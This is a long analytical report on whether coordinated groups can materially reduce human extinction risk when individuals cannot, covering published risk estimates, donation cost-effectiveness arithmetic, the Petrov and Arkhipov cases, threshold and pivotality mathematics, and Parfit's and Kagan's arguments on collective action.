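# Whether a large coordinated group can reduce the risk of human extinction when no individual can

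## The claim and the terms it uses

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a stated period. This report uses a century unless it gives another period beside a figure. Some possible causes are outside human control, such as the impact of a large asteroid. Others come from human activity, including nuclear war, engineered pathogens, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and extreme climate change. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviewed the literature on both in *Extinction of the human species* and concluded that extinction from natural causes is extremely unlikely and that the figures for human causes are far more uncertain.

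If people create most of the risk of human extinction, they can presumably lower it by acting differently, but hardly anyone seems able to do so alone. One person who gives up flying does not noticeably cool the planet, and one who campaigns against nuclear weapons does not noticeably improve humanity's chances of survival. But emissions fall when enough people, firms and states cut them, and it is natural to hope that extinction risk would fall in the same way.

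### The argument in four steps

Written out, the hope is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. No individual can materially reduce extinction risk.
2. A large coordinated group could materially reduce it.
3. People can feasibly form such a group and keep it together.
4. So people none of whom could do it alone can together materially reduce the risk.

The premise that no individual can reduce the risk of human extinction is universal, so one exception refutes it. The inventor of a cheap defence against engineered pathogens might be an exception, and so might a very rich donor. If a few such people exist, the premise has to be narrowed to people of ordinary means, but it still matters to nearly everyone.

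A group could fail to have a material effect because the risk is already too small for any group to reduce by much. It could also fail because it leaves out the party that poses the risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that advances in biology are lowering the cost and skill needed to make dangerous agents, which may in future allow small groups to cause a global catastrophe. A treaty among all the world's governments would not by itself stop a sect from making such agents.

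Feasible means reasonably likely to succeed if the people concerned try, not merely possible. The premise about feasibility is false if nobody could assemble a large enough group, or if its members would drift away before finishing the work. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, the philosopher Toby Ord recalled that he had expected a clear and present danger to unite humanity. In the Covid-19 pandemic, he observed, the unity lasted a few months, and then people polarised along existing national and political lines.

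The three premises establish the conclusion only if people could feasibly form a group that could lower the risk. An agreement among all nuclear-armed states might be effective but impossible to achieve, while three allied nuclear-armed states could reach an agreement that would change little. The conclusion also fails if building the group creates new dangers as large as those it removes. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a worry of this kind, that stakes as high as extinction could be used to justify pre-emptive military action or authoritarian government.

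The argument does not imply that any particular person ought to join. Someone could accept all four statements and still ask why she should bother, given how little depends on her.

### What counts as a reduction

Suppose the risk of human extinction this century is 5%, and a certain arms treaty would lower it to 4%. The absolute reduction is the fall in the probability itself, which is one percentage point. The relative reduction is that fall as a share of the starting risk, which is one fifth. The distinction matters because the same relative reduction gives a smaller absolute reduction when the starting risk is lower. Cutting a 1% risk by one fifth lowers it by 0.2 percentage points, while cutting a 0.05% risk by one fifth lowers it by 0.01 points.

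The argument calls a reduction in extinction risk material if it is an absolute reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. This threshold is a stipulation, and readers can choose another. It is a reasonable one, since with about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 points would save eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive now. Some serious efforts would still fall short of it. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, defends the importance of such efforts. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, she conservatively estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would achieve an absolute reduction of at least 1 in 100,000, which is a hundredth of the threshold.

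The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happens if a person or group acts and what would have happened otherwise. If the states in the treaty example would have disarmed partway without the treaty, lowering the risk to 4.5% anyway, the treaty's counterfactual effect is 0.5 points, even though the risk fell by a full point after the signing. A diplomat whose work raises the treaty's chance of success from 50% to 51% has a counterfactual effect of 1% of those 0.5 points, or 0.005 points. The treaty's effect is five times the 0.1-point mark and the diplomat's is a twentieth of it, so in this example the premise about individuals holds for her and the premise about groups is also true.

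An estimate of a risk can fall without the risk itself falling. Ord illustrates this with two pieces of good news about the climate. People have reduced the danger by limiting emissions, which has put the world on a lower emissions path than business as usual. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity (the warming that follows from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide) from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming seem less probable but didn't change how the atmosphere behaves.

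### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Much of the literature concerns existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples in which humanity survives. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds technological civilisation. A totalitarian regime might take lasting control of the world, or climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

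Neither notion is perfectly precise. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement on what "humanity" means in discussions of its extinction, and Greaves points out that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a cause for concern if the species slowly evolved into a successor. This imprecision hardly matters for a claim about the coming century. The distinction between extinction and the wider notion matters a good deal, because a group could lower one risk while raising the other. A world government that suppressed every dangerous technology, for example, might make extinction less likely but permanent tyranny more likely.

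Greaves adds that philosophers dispute whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all. The four-step argument doesn't depend on the answer, since it concerns only how probable extinction is and who can change that probability.

### One person, a crowd and a coordinated group

The "we" in "we could prevent this" can mean one person, many people who act alike without any agreement, or a coordinated group. A coordinated group consists of people, firms or states whose choices depend on one another through agreement, shared rules or conditional promises.

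Crowds and coordinated groups are easy to confuse because they can have the same total effect. If solar panels become cheap and millions of households buy them, emissions fall just as they would under a treaty. But these households are a crowd, because none of them bought panels on condition that the neighbours did. If prices rose again, the buying would stop and nobody would be in a position to object. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research on mirror bacteria. The molecules of these synthetic organisms would have the opposite handedness to those of all known life, so the bacteria might evade immune systems. Laboratories that each read the warning and independently lose interest are a crowd. They would be a coordinated group if each stayed away on the understanding that its rivals would too, and would reconsider if a rival began. Joining a coordinated group can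 change what the other members do, so a member's counterfactual effect may exceed her direct contribution.

A government is a coordinated group in this sense. Citizens pay taxes under a law that also binds other citizens, and officials follow rules they expect their colleagues to follow. A treaty body is another example, with states as its members. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals and was due to expire in February 2026, made each side's restraint depend on the other's. The Bletchley Declaration on AI, which 28 countries and the European Union signed in 2023, is a weaker case because states can share a concern without making their conduct depend on one another's.

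Heads of government complicate the premise that no individual can reduce the risk of human extinction. A president who signs a treaty may be pivotal, meaning that her participation changes the outcome, and her counterfactual effect may then be large. Yet she can act on that scale only because many other people carry out her decisions. One can exclude office-holders for that reason, but the premise then applies only to private individuals.

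Humanity as a whole is not a coordinated group. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes critics who argue that talking about humanity as a single, unified agent hides how unequally responsibility is distributed, because a small number of mostly northern countries produce the risks of nuclear arsenals and advanced AI, while people everywhere bear them. Their criticism is about justice, but it is also relevant to who has to coordinate. For some dangers, a "large" group's power may matter more than how many people are in it.

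### Published estimates of the risk

People disagree about how much risk there is to remove. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. In his 2024 talk, he said that none of the four component figures he discussed had changed very much: 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims.

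In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction, according to an analysis Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Over four months, 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on the relevant dangers, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range prediction. The institute published the main results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

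In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gathered answers from 59 people attending a summit on existential security. The question covered permanent human disempowerment as well as extinction. The organisers caution that the group is self-selected and probably leans towards concern.

| Who judged | What they judged | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk experts surveyed by Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% |
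| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | 1 in 6 (about 17%) |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% (median) |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 6% (median) |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders*, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | To 2100 | 25% (median); answers from 5% to 95% |

The lowest and highest central figures differ by a factor of 25, partly because they answer different questions. One respondent in 2026 put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant further chance of disempowerment. Commentators often confuse extinction with existential catastrophe. The essay *The Extinction Tournament* treats Ord's figure as an estimate of extinction and calls it 16 times the superforecasters'. The headline of Stern (2023), *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, does the same, although the article itself refers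 to existential catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 if AI advances rapidly. This could also be mistaken for an estimate of extinction, but "global catastrophe" there means the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years.

Wording does not explain everything. The experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same question and ended up a factor of six apart.

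All the totals leave room for a material reduction, which is 0.1 percentage points. Starting from 1%, a group would have to remove a tenth of the risk, and starting from 6%, about a sixtieth. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens, so eliminating either danger completely would not be enough. Only AI, at 0.38%, exceeded the threshold, and among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other participants' forecasts, the figure for AI was 0.088%. Whether a group devoted to one danger could materially reduce extinction risk therefore depends heavily on whose estimates one accepts. Ord's estimates for pandemics and AI each leave ample room, though they include catastrophes short of extinction.

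### Judgements, not frequencies

Nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires. ÓhÉigeartaigh names three obstacles to assigning robust probabilities: some of the events are extremely rare, some of the dangers have no precedent, and some scenarios involve several interacting threats.

In 2019, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to calculate that the chance of natural causes driving humans extinct is below 1 in 870,000 per year, or less than about 1 in 8,700 per century. Baum has cautioned that the past record does not reflect the fragility of modern civilisation. No comparable record exists for nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI, which make up most of the higher estimates of total risk.

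Ord says his numbers show the right order of magnitude, but that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The review *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds even that margin surprisingly narrow. This is a reasonable criticism, because a factor of three implies a lot of confidence about events that have never happened.

Forecasting tournaments face the same difficulty. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that feedback on accuracy arrives slowly in this field. For questions beyond 2030, the institute therefore rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, but there is little evidence that people who are good at this are also accurate about the distant future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters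 did not materially change each other's views in four months of argument. They suggest that participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed.

The same limits apply to reductions in risk, since nobody can observe the chance of extinction falling from 5% to 4%. People can observe quantities that plausibly affect it, such as the number of nuclear warheads in the world, which fell from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023. How much the chance of extinction fell with that number is a matter of judgement.

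## How much one person can change the risk of extinction

The four-step argument starts from the premise that no individual can materially reduce extinction risk. Donations are a good way to test this premise, because philosophers have estimated what a given sum might achieve. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) estimates how much a philanthropist's $10,000 donation would lower the probability of a catastrophe in the next hundred years. The estimated absolute reduction is 1 in 33,000 trillion if the money goes to detecting large asteroids, 1 in 50 trillion if it goes to pandemic prevention, and 1 in 10 billion if it goes to AI safety research. A material reduction is at least 1 in 1,000, so even the AI figure is ten million times too small.

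### Where the estimates come from

Each estimate is a product of three numbers: the size of the risk, the fraction of it that a large programme would remove, and Shivani's share of the programme's cost. For AI, Kosonen assumes a risk of 0.1% over the century and supposes that $1 billion of spending would remove 1% of it. Shivani's $10,000 is one of 100,000 such donations in $1 billion, so her reduction is

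0.001 × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 0.0000000001, or 1 in 10 billion.

The last of the three factors is simple arithmetic, but the other two are assumptions that Kosonen takes from Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which argues that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. Greaves and MacAskill report that expert judgement tends to put the probability of existential catastrophe from highly advanced AI at 1–10%, and that the median answer in one survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%. They use 0.1%, which they think even a highly conservative assessor would accept. The 1% cut is their own estimate of the least that carefully targeted spending would achieve, and they acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates. Their 0.1% also covers outcomes "as bad as or worse than human extinction", such as permanent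 rule by a hostile AI over a large population, so the probability of extinction alone must be smaller, but they do not give a figure for it.

The asteroid figure rests on better evidence. Astronomers have searched more than 99% of the sky for asteroids at least 10 km across, and the remaining chance that one hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Kosonen assumes such an impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, which makes the extinction risk 1 in 15 billion. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion, and she assumes advance warning would cut the risk by a twentieth. Shivani would pay for 1/120,000 of the search.

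For pandemics, the least reliable input is the estimate of the risk itself. In 2017 Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the chance of an extinction-level pandemic within a century, and their estimates ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill excluded the highest estimate, which came from a method its own inventors had called flawed, and averaged the other two to get about 1 in 22,000. Kosonen combines this with an estimate that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would remove at least 1% of the risk. That is a very expensive way to prevent extinction, because most of the money would go to ordinary health care. A project aimed at the worst pathogens might reduce the risk more per dollar.

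On these inputs, the premise about individuals looks very safe, but the premise that a large group could materially reduce the risk looks doubtful. A hundred thousand donors like Shivani would together give $1 billion, which lowers the risk by only 1 in 100,000. To achieve a material reduction, they would have to eliminate the AI risk completely. Eliminating the risk from large asteroids or from pandemics would not be enough, since Kosonen's figures put those risks at only 1 in 15 billion and 1 in 22,000.

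### If the risk is larger or the money goes further

Greaves and MacAskill chose low numbers to show that spending on AI safety is worthwhile even on cautious assumptions, for which a lower bound is enough. Showing that individuals can do very little requires an upper bound, so a fair test of that claim uses higher inputs. For AI, the table assumes a risk of 5% rather than 0.1%, and a programme that removes a tenth of the risk rather than a hundredth. The last column gives the price of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction if every further dollar does as much good as the first.

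| AI risk over the century | Fraction removed by $1 billion | Reduction from $1 billion | Reduction from $10,000 | Price of a material reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | $100 billion (removes the whole risk) |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | $10 billion (removes the whole risk) |
| 5% | 1% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 million | $2 billion |
| 5% | 10% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 million | $200 million |

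Every effect in the last row is 500 times as large as in the first. The $1 billion lowers the risk by half a percentage point, five times what counts as material, but Shivani's own effect is still tiny. No choice of the first two inputs could make it material, because her share of the programme is 1 in 100,000. Even if extinction were otherwise certain and the $1 billion prevented it completely, her gift would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000.

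This ceiling depends on giving Shivani a proportional share of the programme's effect. Greaves and MacAskill call the proportional calculation naive but approximately correct. They point out that organisations working on these risks accept gifts of any size, and that the first dollars usually do more good than later ones because sensible funders pay for the best projects first. If that's right, a small gift to a neglected field could do more than its proportional share. When they wrote, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus spent under $30 million a year on it, and the best projects available then may since have been funded. The calculation could also overstate the effect of Shivani's gift if a programme achieves nothing until its budget reaches some minimum. Her gift would then probably change nothing, with a small chance of bringing the budget up to that minimum.

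People can give their careers as well as their money. Greaves and MacAskill discuss Adam, a graduate choosing between development economics and AI safety research, and think much the same reasoning applies to him. If his whole career is worth $10 million of well-spent donations, which is a generous assumption, he lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million on the inputs in the first row of the table and by 1 in 20,000 on those in the last row. That is far more than Shivani achieves, but it is still at best a twentieth of a material reduction.

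### Small effects and worthless ones

An effect can be far too small to count as material and still be worth having. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10 billion reduction in the chance that everyone dies saves 0.8 lives in expectation. On the inputs in the last row of the table, the same $10,000 saves 400 lives in expectation. Kosonen estimates that $10,000 spent on malaria bednets saves about 2.5 lives. She calculates that Shivani's other options would beat the bednets only if the expected number of people in the far future exceeded 25 billion for AI safety, 125 trillion for pandemic prevention and 83,000 trillion for asteroid detection.

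People who say that one person can't make a difference often seem to mean that her effort is worthless, which does not follow from its being small. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (Lewis, Srna et al., 2024) reports nine experiments on this tendency. Participants often thought an action worthwhile when many people took it but not when one person did, even though the expected ratio of costs to benefits was the same. The researchers found this pattern in adults and children, in individualist and collectivist populations, in elected policymakers' judgements of policies, and in how lawyers and judges interpreted a lawsuit about climate policy. They conclude that people underestimate individual impact on collective problems.

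*Does One Person Make a Difference?* reports a "many-one effect" across 13 experiments with 8,402 participants. In its example, someone might believe that cleaner air justifies the inconvenience if 10,000 people walk to work instead of driving, but not if one person does. In some experiments, different people judged the single actor and the crowd, and in others the same people judged both. Some participants also made real decisions about how others should spend bonus payments. Both papers draw on policymakers, lawyers, judges and children, so they probably share some experiments and should not be counted as independent confirmations.

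Preferring the crowd could be sensible if, for example, one fewer car does nothing for the air while 10,000 fewer cars noticeably improve it. The researchers therefore ran five experiments with scenarios designed to limit such justifications, for instance by making each additional person contribute less than the one before. A single person then achieves more relative to the sacrifice involved than the crowd does, but participants still favoured the crowd. The proposed explanation is that people compare a social benefit with the size of the whole problem, which makes one person's contribution look like nothing, but do not shrink the personal sacrifice in the same way.

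Some related work fits this explanation. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Overcoming Pseudoinefficacy with the Collective Aggregation Effect* describes research by Camilleri and Larrick, who told participants that one person would save 14 cents and about half a kilogram of carbon dioxide by watching 20% less television for a week. The researchers found that messages which add up such savings over many people can make people more willing to act. But people overrate some individual actions. In a preregistered American experiment with 3,946 participants, *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors* found that people overestimated the emissions saved by recycling and efficient appliances, and underestimated the saving from avoiding one long flight.

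These results undermine the appeal to common sense, although none of them concerns extinction or shows that Shivani's true effect is larger than 1 in 10 billion. Many people would accept the premise about individuals without calculating anything, but the experiments suggest that they would feel much the same about a case in which one person's effort was plainly worthwhile. Support for the premise therefore has to come from the arithmetic.

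### Two Soviet officers

The arithmetic for people who add a little to a large effort does not apply to someone who happens to be in a position where a single decision might start or prevent a nuclear war. The usual examples are two Soviet officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. According to Orlov, Savitsky then controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting the political officer and Arkhipov, a senior officer on board. In the popular version, Arkhipov prevented the launch by refusing his consent.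 Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky came close to firing. Arkhipov may well have mattered, but the evidence that his choice was decisive is thin because it depends mainly on Orlov's memory.

Petrov's case is better documented. He was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983, when the satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. His former commander later confirmed the incident in public, so there is little doubt that Petrov made the judgement. It is much less certain that war would have followed if he had reported a real attack. He could not launch anything himself. The Soviet leaders would have had to decide on retaliation, and within minutes their ground radars would have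 found no missiles. In 2006 the Russian government insisted that nobody could have ordered a nuclear strike on the word of a single warning system. Governments have an obvious interest in saying such things, and the alarm came at a very tense time, a few weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. Even so, several other people would also have had to make mistakes for a war to start.

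A nuclear war also might not have caused extinction. Blast and radiation would have killed enormous numbers of people in the countries under attack, and smoke in the upper atmosphere might have ruined harvests around the world. Humanity would have died out only if these effects had killed everyone, even in remote places such as New Zealand. That seems less likely for a war in 1962 than for one in 1983, when the arsenals were much larger.

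An officer's effect on extinction risk is how much his choice changed the chance of all-out war, multiplied by the chance that such a war would have ended in extinction. If the chance of extinction given war is 1%, his choice was material if it lowered the chance of war by at least 10 percentage points. If it is 0.1%, his choice was material only if war was certain without him and impossible with him. The superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.074% chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 gives a rough idea of which figure is more realistic. If the chance of all-out war in that period is one in ten, their estimate implies a 0.7% chance of extinction given war, and an officer would have had to lower the chance of war by about 14 points. It is possible that either man did so, but nobody has shown it.

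### Donors, leaders and founders

Very rich donors are a more predictable exception, because they can decide in advance to have a large effect. On the most favourable inputs in the table, $200 million is enough for a material reduction, and many people own more than that. On the least favourable inputs, a donor would need $100 billion and would have to eliminate the risk entirely. Whether a billionaire can materially reduce extinction risk therefore depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. The true cost is probably higher than the table suggests, since later dollars tend to do less good than earlier ones. A donor also makes less difference if other funders would have paid for some of the same work.

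The case is stronger for heads of state in a nuclear crisis. In October 1962 President Kennedy chose a naval blockade of Cuba when some of his advisers wanted air strikes, and this plausibly changed the chance of war by more than 10 percentage points. But like the two officers, Kennedy had this influence because of his position in a large organisation whose members carried out his orders.

Some decisions outside government also affect everyone. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single research team that synthesised the horsepox virus and published its genome, when other researchers might have chosen not to on biosecurity grounds. But a scientist who can endanger the world does not necessarily have equal power to make it safer.

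The founder of a movement or research institute may not need wealth or political office to change the risk materially. Suppose she persuades others to put $1 billion into AI safety that they would otherwise have spent on something unrelated. With the inputs in the last row of the table, her counterfactual effect is a reduction of half a percentage point, well above what counts as material. The effect would be smaller if someone else would have founded a similar institute a few years later. Her first donor and her best researcher may have been just as indispensable, in which case the whole reduction depended on each of the three. Adding their counterfactual effects together would then count the same reduction three times.

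The founder succeeds only because other people change what they do. If the premise is about what a person can achieve while everyone else carries on as before, she is not a counterexample. The officers, presidents and billionaires might be counterexamples, so the premise needs a restriction to exclude them. The defensible premise is that no typical individual acting alone can materially reduce extinction risk. A typical individual has no great fortune, high office or control over a dangerous weapon or technology, and acts alone if her choice does not change what others contribute.

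This narrower premise still applies to nearly everyone and does not depend on which estimate of AI risk is right. It could be false if some very cheap and very effective project lacks funding. For $10,000 to materially reduce the risk, the project would have to be 20,000 times as cost-effective as AI safety spending is under the most favourable inputs in the table.

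## How a group can have a large effect when each member has a small one

The estimates for a $10,000 donation divided a whole programme's effect equally among its donors, which assumes that the donors' effects add up. Some people doubt this because they think that if one person's contribution is next to nothing, many such contributions should also add up to next to nothing.

### Adding up the steps

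Let N be the number of people who could take part in some joint effort, and let R(k) be the risk of extinction when k of them do. Call the group's whole effect D, so that D = R(0) − R(N). Now imagine the people joining one at a time. The first person changes the risk by R(0) − R(1), the next by R(1) − R(2), and so on to the last. Adding up these steps gives

[R(0) − R(1)] + [R(1) − R(2)] + … + [R(N−1) − R(N)] = R(0) − R(N) = D.

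Every term between R(0) and R(N) occurs once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so these terms cancel. The group's effect is therefore the sum of N steps, and the average step is D/N. Since the steps can't all be smaller than their average, at least one is D/N or more.

Suppose a million people can lower the risk by one percentage point, which is ten times a material reduction. Each added person then lowers it by an average of 0.01 divided by 1,000,000, or 1 in 100 million. The group could have its large effect even if adding each person lowered the risk by only that much, but not if adding each person had no effect. So if the group can lower the risk, at some point adding one more person must lower it.

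The philosopher Allan Gibbard applied the same reasoning to people who cheat during a gas shortage. He argued that if the cheats together cause a calamity, at least one of them must make things worse, given how many others are already cheating. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes the passage.

The derivation needs few assumptions. Members can differ in importance, since the steps sum to D whatever order the members join in. Some steps may be negative, if an extra member gets in the way, but then other steps must be larger to compensate.

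A group can make a large difference even if none of its members does. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a hundred miners trapped by rising water. The weight of four people on a platform is enough to raise the lift and save all the miners, but five people stand on it. If any one of the five had stayed away, the other four would still have saved the miners, so each person's counterfactual effect is zero. Adding people to an empty platform one at a time saves 0, 0, 0, 100 and 0 additional lives, and removing any one of the five reverses only the last step.

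### Why a member cannot expect the average

A member deciding whether to join does not know how many others will. Her expected effect is an average of the steps, with the step from k−1 to k weighted by the probability that exactly k−1 others join. If every number of others from 0 to N−1 is equally likely, each weight is 1/N and her expected effect is D/N. If some numbers are much more likely than others, her expected effect can be much larger or smaller than D/N.

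This matters most when the joint effort achieves nothing below a threshold number of participants. Suppose again that a million people could take part. If at least 500,000 do, the risk falls by one percentage point, and otherwise it doesn't change. The average step is still 1 in 100 million, but the step from 499,999 to 500,000 participants is a full percentage point and all the others are zero. A member's joining therefore changes the risk only if exactly 499,999 of the others join.

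If each of the others joins independently with a probability of 50%, a member has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding whether the group reaches the threshold. By joining, she then lowers the risk by 1 in 125,000 in expectation, which is 800 times the average step. If the probability is 49%, about 490,000 people will join, give or take several hundred, and the group will almost certainly miss the threshold. Her chance of being pivotal falls by a factor of about e^200, to roughly 1 in 10^90. At 51% it is just as small, because the others will almost certainly pass the threshold without her.

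These extreme figures depend on knowing the joining rate exactly, which nobody does. The table shows how her expected effect changes with what she knows.

| What she knows about the joining rate | Her chance of being pivotal | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 50% | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 125,000 |
| It is between 45% and 55%, with every rate equally likely | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
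| It could equally well be any rate from 0% to 100% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| It is exactly 49% | 1 in 10^90 | 1 in 10^92 |

Her expected effect equals D/N only if she knows nothing about the joining rate. People who know a little more will usually have reason to expect either a larger effect or a much smaller one.

An organiser, by contrast, can change the joining rate itself. Raising it from 49% to 51%, by winning over about 20,000 of the million people, takes the group from practically certain failure to practically certain success and lowers the risk by the full percentage point. Closer to the threshold, fewer recruits are enough. Raising the rate from 49.9% to 50% takes only a thousand people and increases the group's chance of success from about 2% to about 50%. This lowers the risk by almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the smallest reduction that counts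 as material.

Organisers can also waste their efforts. Raising the rate from 40% to 41% brings in 10,000 people but achieves nothing unless others continue the work.

### Many attempts at the same thing

Some joint efforts have no threshold for participation. Suppose many people work separately on a defence against engineered pathogens, and one success is enough. If each of N attempts independently has a probability p of succeeding, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

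1 − (1 − p)^N.

A million independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, give a 63% chance of at least one success. The figure is below 100% because more than one attempt may succeed. The first attempt adds one in a million to the group's chance, and the last adds only 0.37 in a million, since someone else has probably already succeeded. If a working defence would lower extinction risk by one percentage point, the group lowers it by 0.63 points in expectation. The last participant lowers it by about 1 in 270 million. Her effect is tiny, but it doesn't depend on an exact number of other people taking part.

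The same formula applies to accidents. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of catastrophe of one in a million or less per component per day. To add numbers to his example, if there were 100 reactors with 1,000 components each, and every component had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each day, there would be a million such chances every ten days and a 63% probability of catastrophe in that time.

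The gain from numbers can disappear if the attempts are not independent. Suppose every team working on the defence relies on the same assumption about how the pathogen spreads, and that no attempt can succeed if the assumption is false. Let q be the probability that it is true. To keep each attempt's overall chance at p, its chance has to be p/q when the assumption holds. The group's chance of success is then

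q × [1 − (1 − p/q)^N],

which can never be greater than q. In every row of the next table there are a million attempts, each with an overall chance of one in a million.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| No shared assumption | 63% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

In the last row, a million people achieve no more than one person would. In the row above it, the first 5,000 attempts provide more than 99% of the group's chance, so the other 995,000 add almost nothing. A participant can't tell which row describes her group from her own one-in-a-million chance alone.

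A group can avoid some of this waste by varying its approach. If the million attempts are spread evenly over a thousand different assumptions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being true, the chance of at least one success rises from 0.1% to about 47%. Coordination therefore helps even when everybody is already willing to work, because people who choose separately may all choose the most fashionable approach.

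### Parfit on shares, sets and small chances

Philosophers have mostly discussed these questions in ethics, particularly as a problem for consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. If what I do makes no difference, a consequentialist seems unable to object to it, even when everyone doing the same has terrible results. Much of this literature starts from Parfit's chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics".

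One mistake is to credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. Suppose five people are about to save a hundred miners, only four are needed, and one of the five could save ten other people elsewhere. If she stays, those ten die needlessly, because the miners would survive without her. Yet counting shares favors staying, since her share of the rescue would be twenty lives. Now suppose only four people are available, all four are needed, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. If she leaves, the hundred miners die, yet counting shares favors leaving, since her share would be only twenty-five lives. Parfit recommends ignoring shares and comparing what happens if she goes with what happens if she stays. By that standard, each of the four in the second case saves a hundred lives. These effects add up to four times the number of miners, but that is no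 objection to the method.

Parfit also thinks it is a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither person's shot changes whether he dies. Parfit argues that both still act wrongly because together they kill him. To exclude bystanders, he defines the group that together causes the harm as the smallest set of people such that the harm would not have happened if they had all acted differently.

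His example of a tiny chance is an American presidential election. He used an estimate that a voter in a large marginal state had about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result. There were about 200 million Americans at the time, so the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate was twice the average benefit per American. If one counted everybody's interests, voting was worthwhile as long as this average was more than half of what the voter gave up by voting. The large number of people affected roughly offsets the small chance. Reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million saves 80 lives in expectation.

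The other two mistakes are to ignore very small effects and to ignore effects that nobody can perceive. Suppose a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which will carry it to a thousand thirsty wounded men in the desert. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. If imperceptible effects didn't count, then once a hundred people had poured in their water, none of the other nine hundred would have any reason to add theirs. Similarly, if a thousand torturers each press a button that imperceptibly increases the current to each of a thousand victims, together they cause severe pain.

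Parfit believed that pain can get slightly worse without the victim noticing. Because he knew that many people disagree, he preferred to explain both cases by what the group does together. He added that a group can be too large. If the water-cart is already full, a latecomer who knows this has no reason to pour in another pint, since it would overflow.

### Kagan's triggers and Nefsky's reply

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to explain such cases without appealing to groups. He thinks they all contain triggers, acts that cause a large change once enough others have acted. In his main example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases don't affect his orders, but after every 25 sales he orders another crate, and 25 more chickens suffer on a factory farm.

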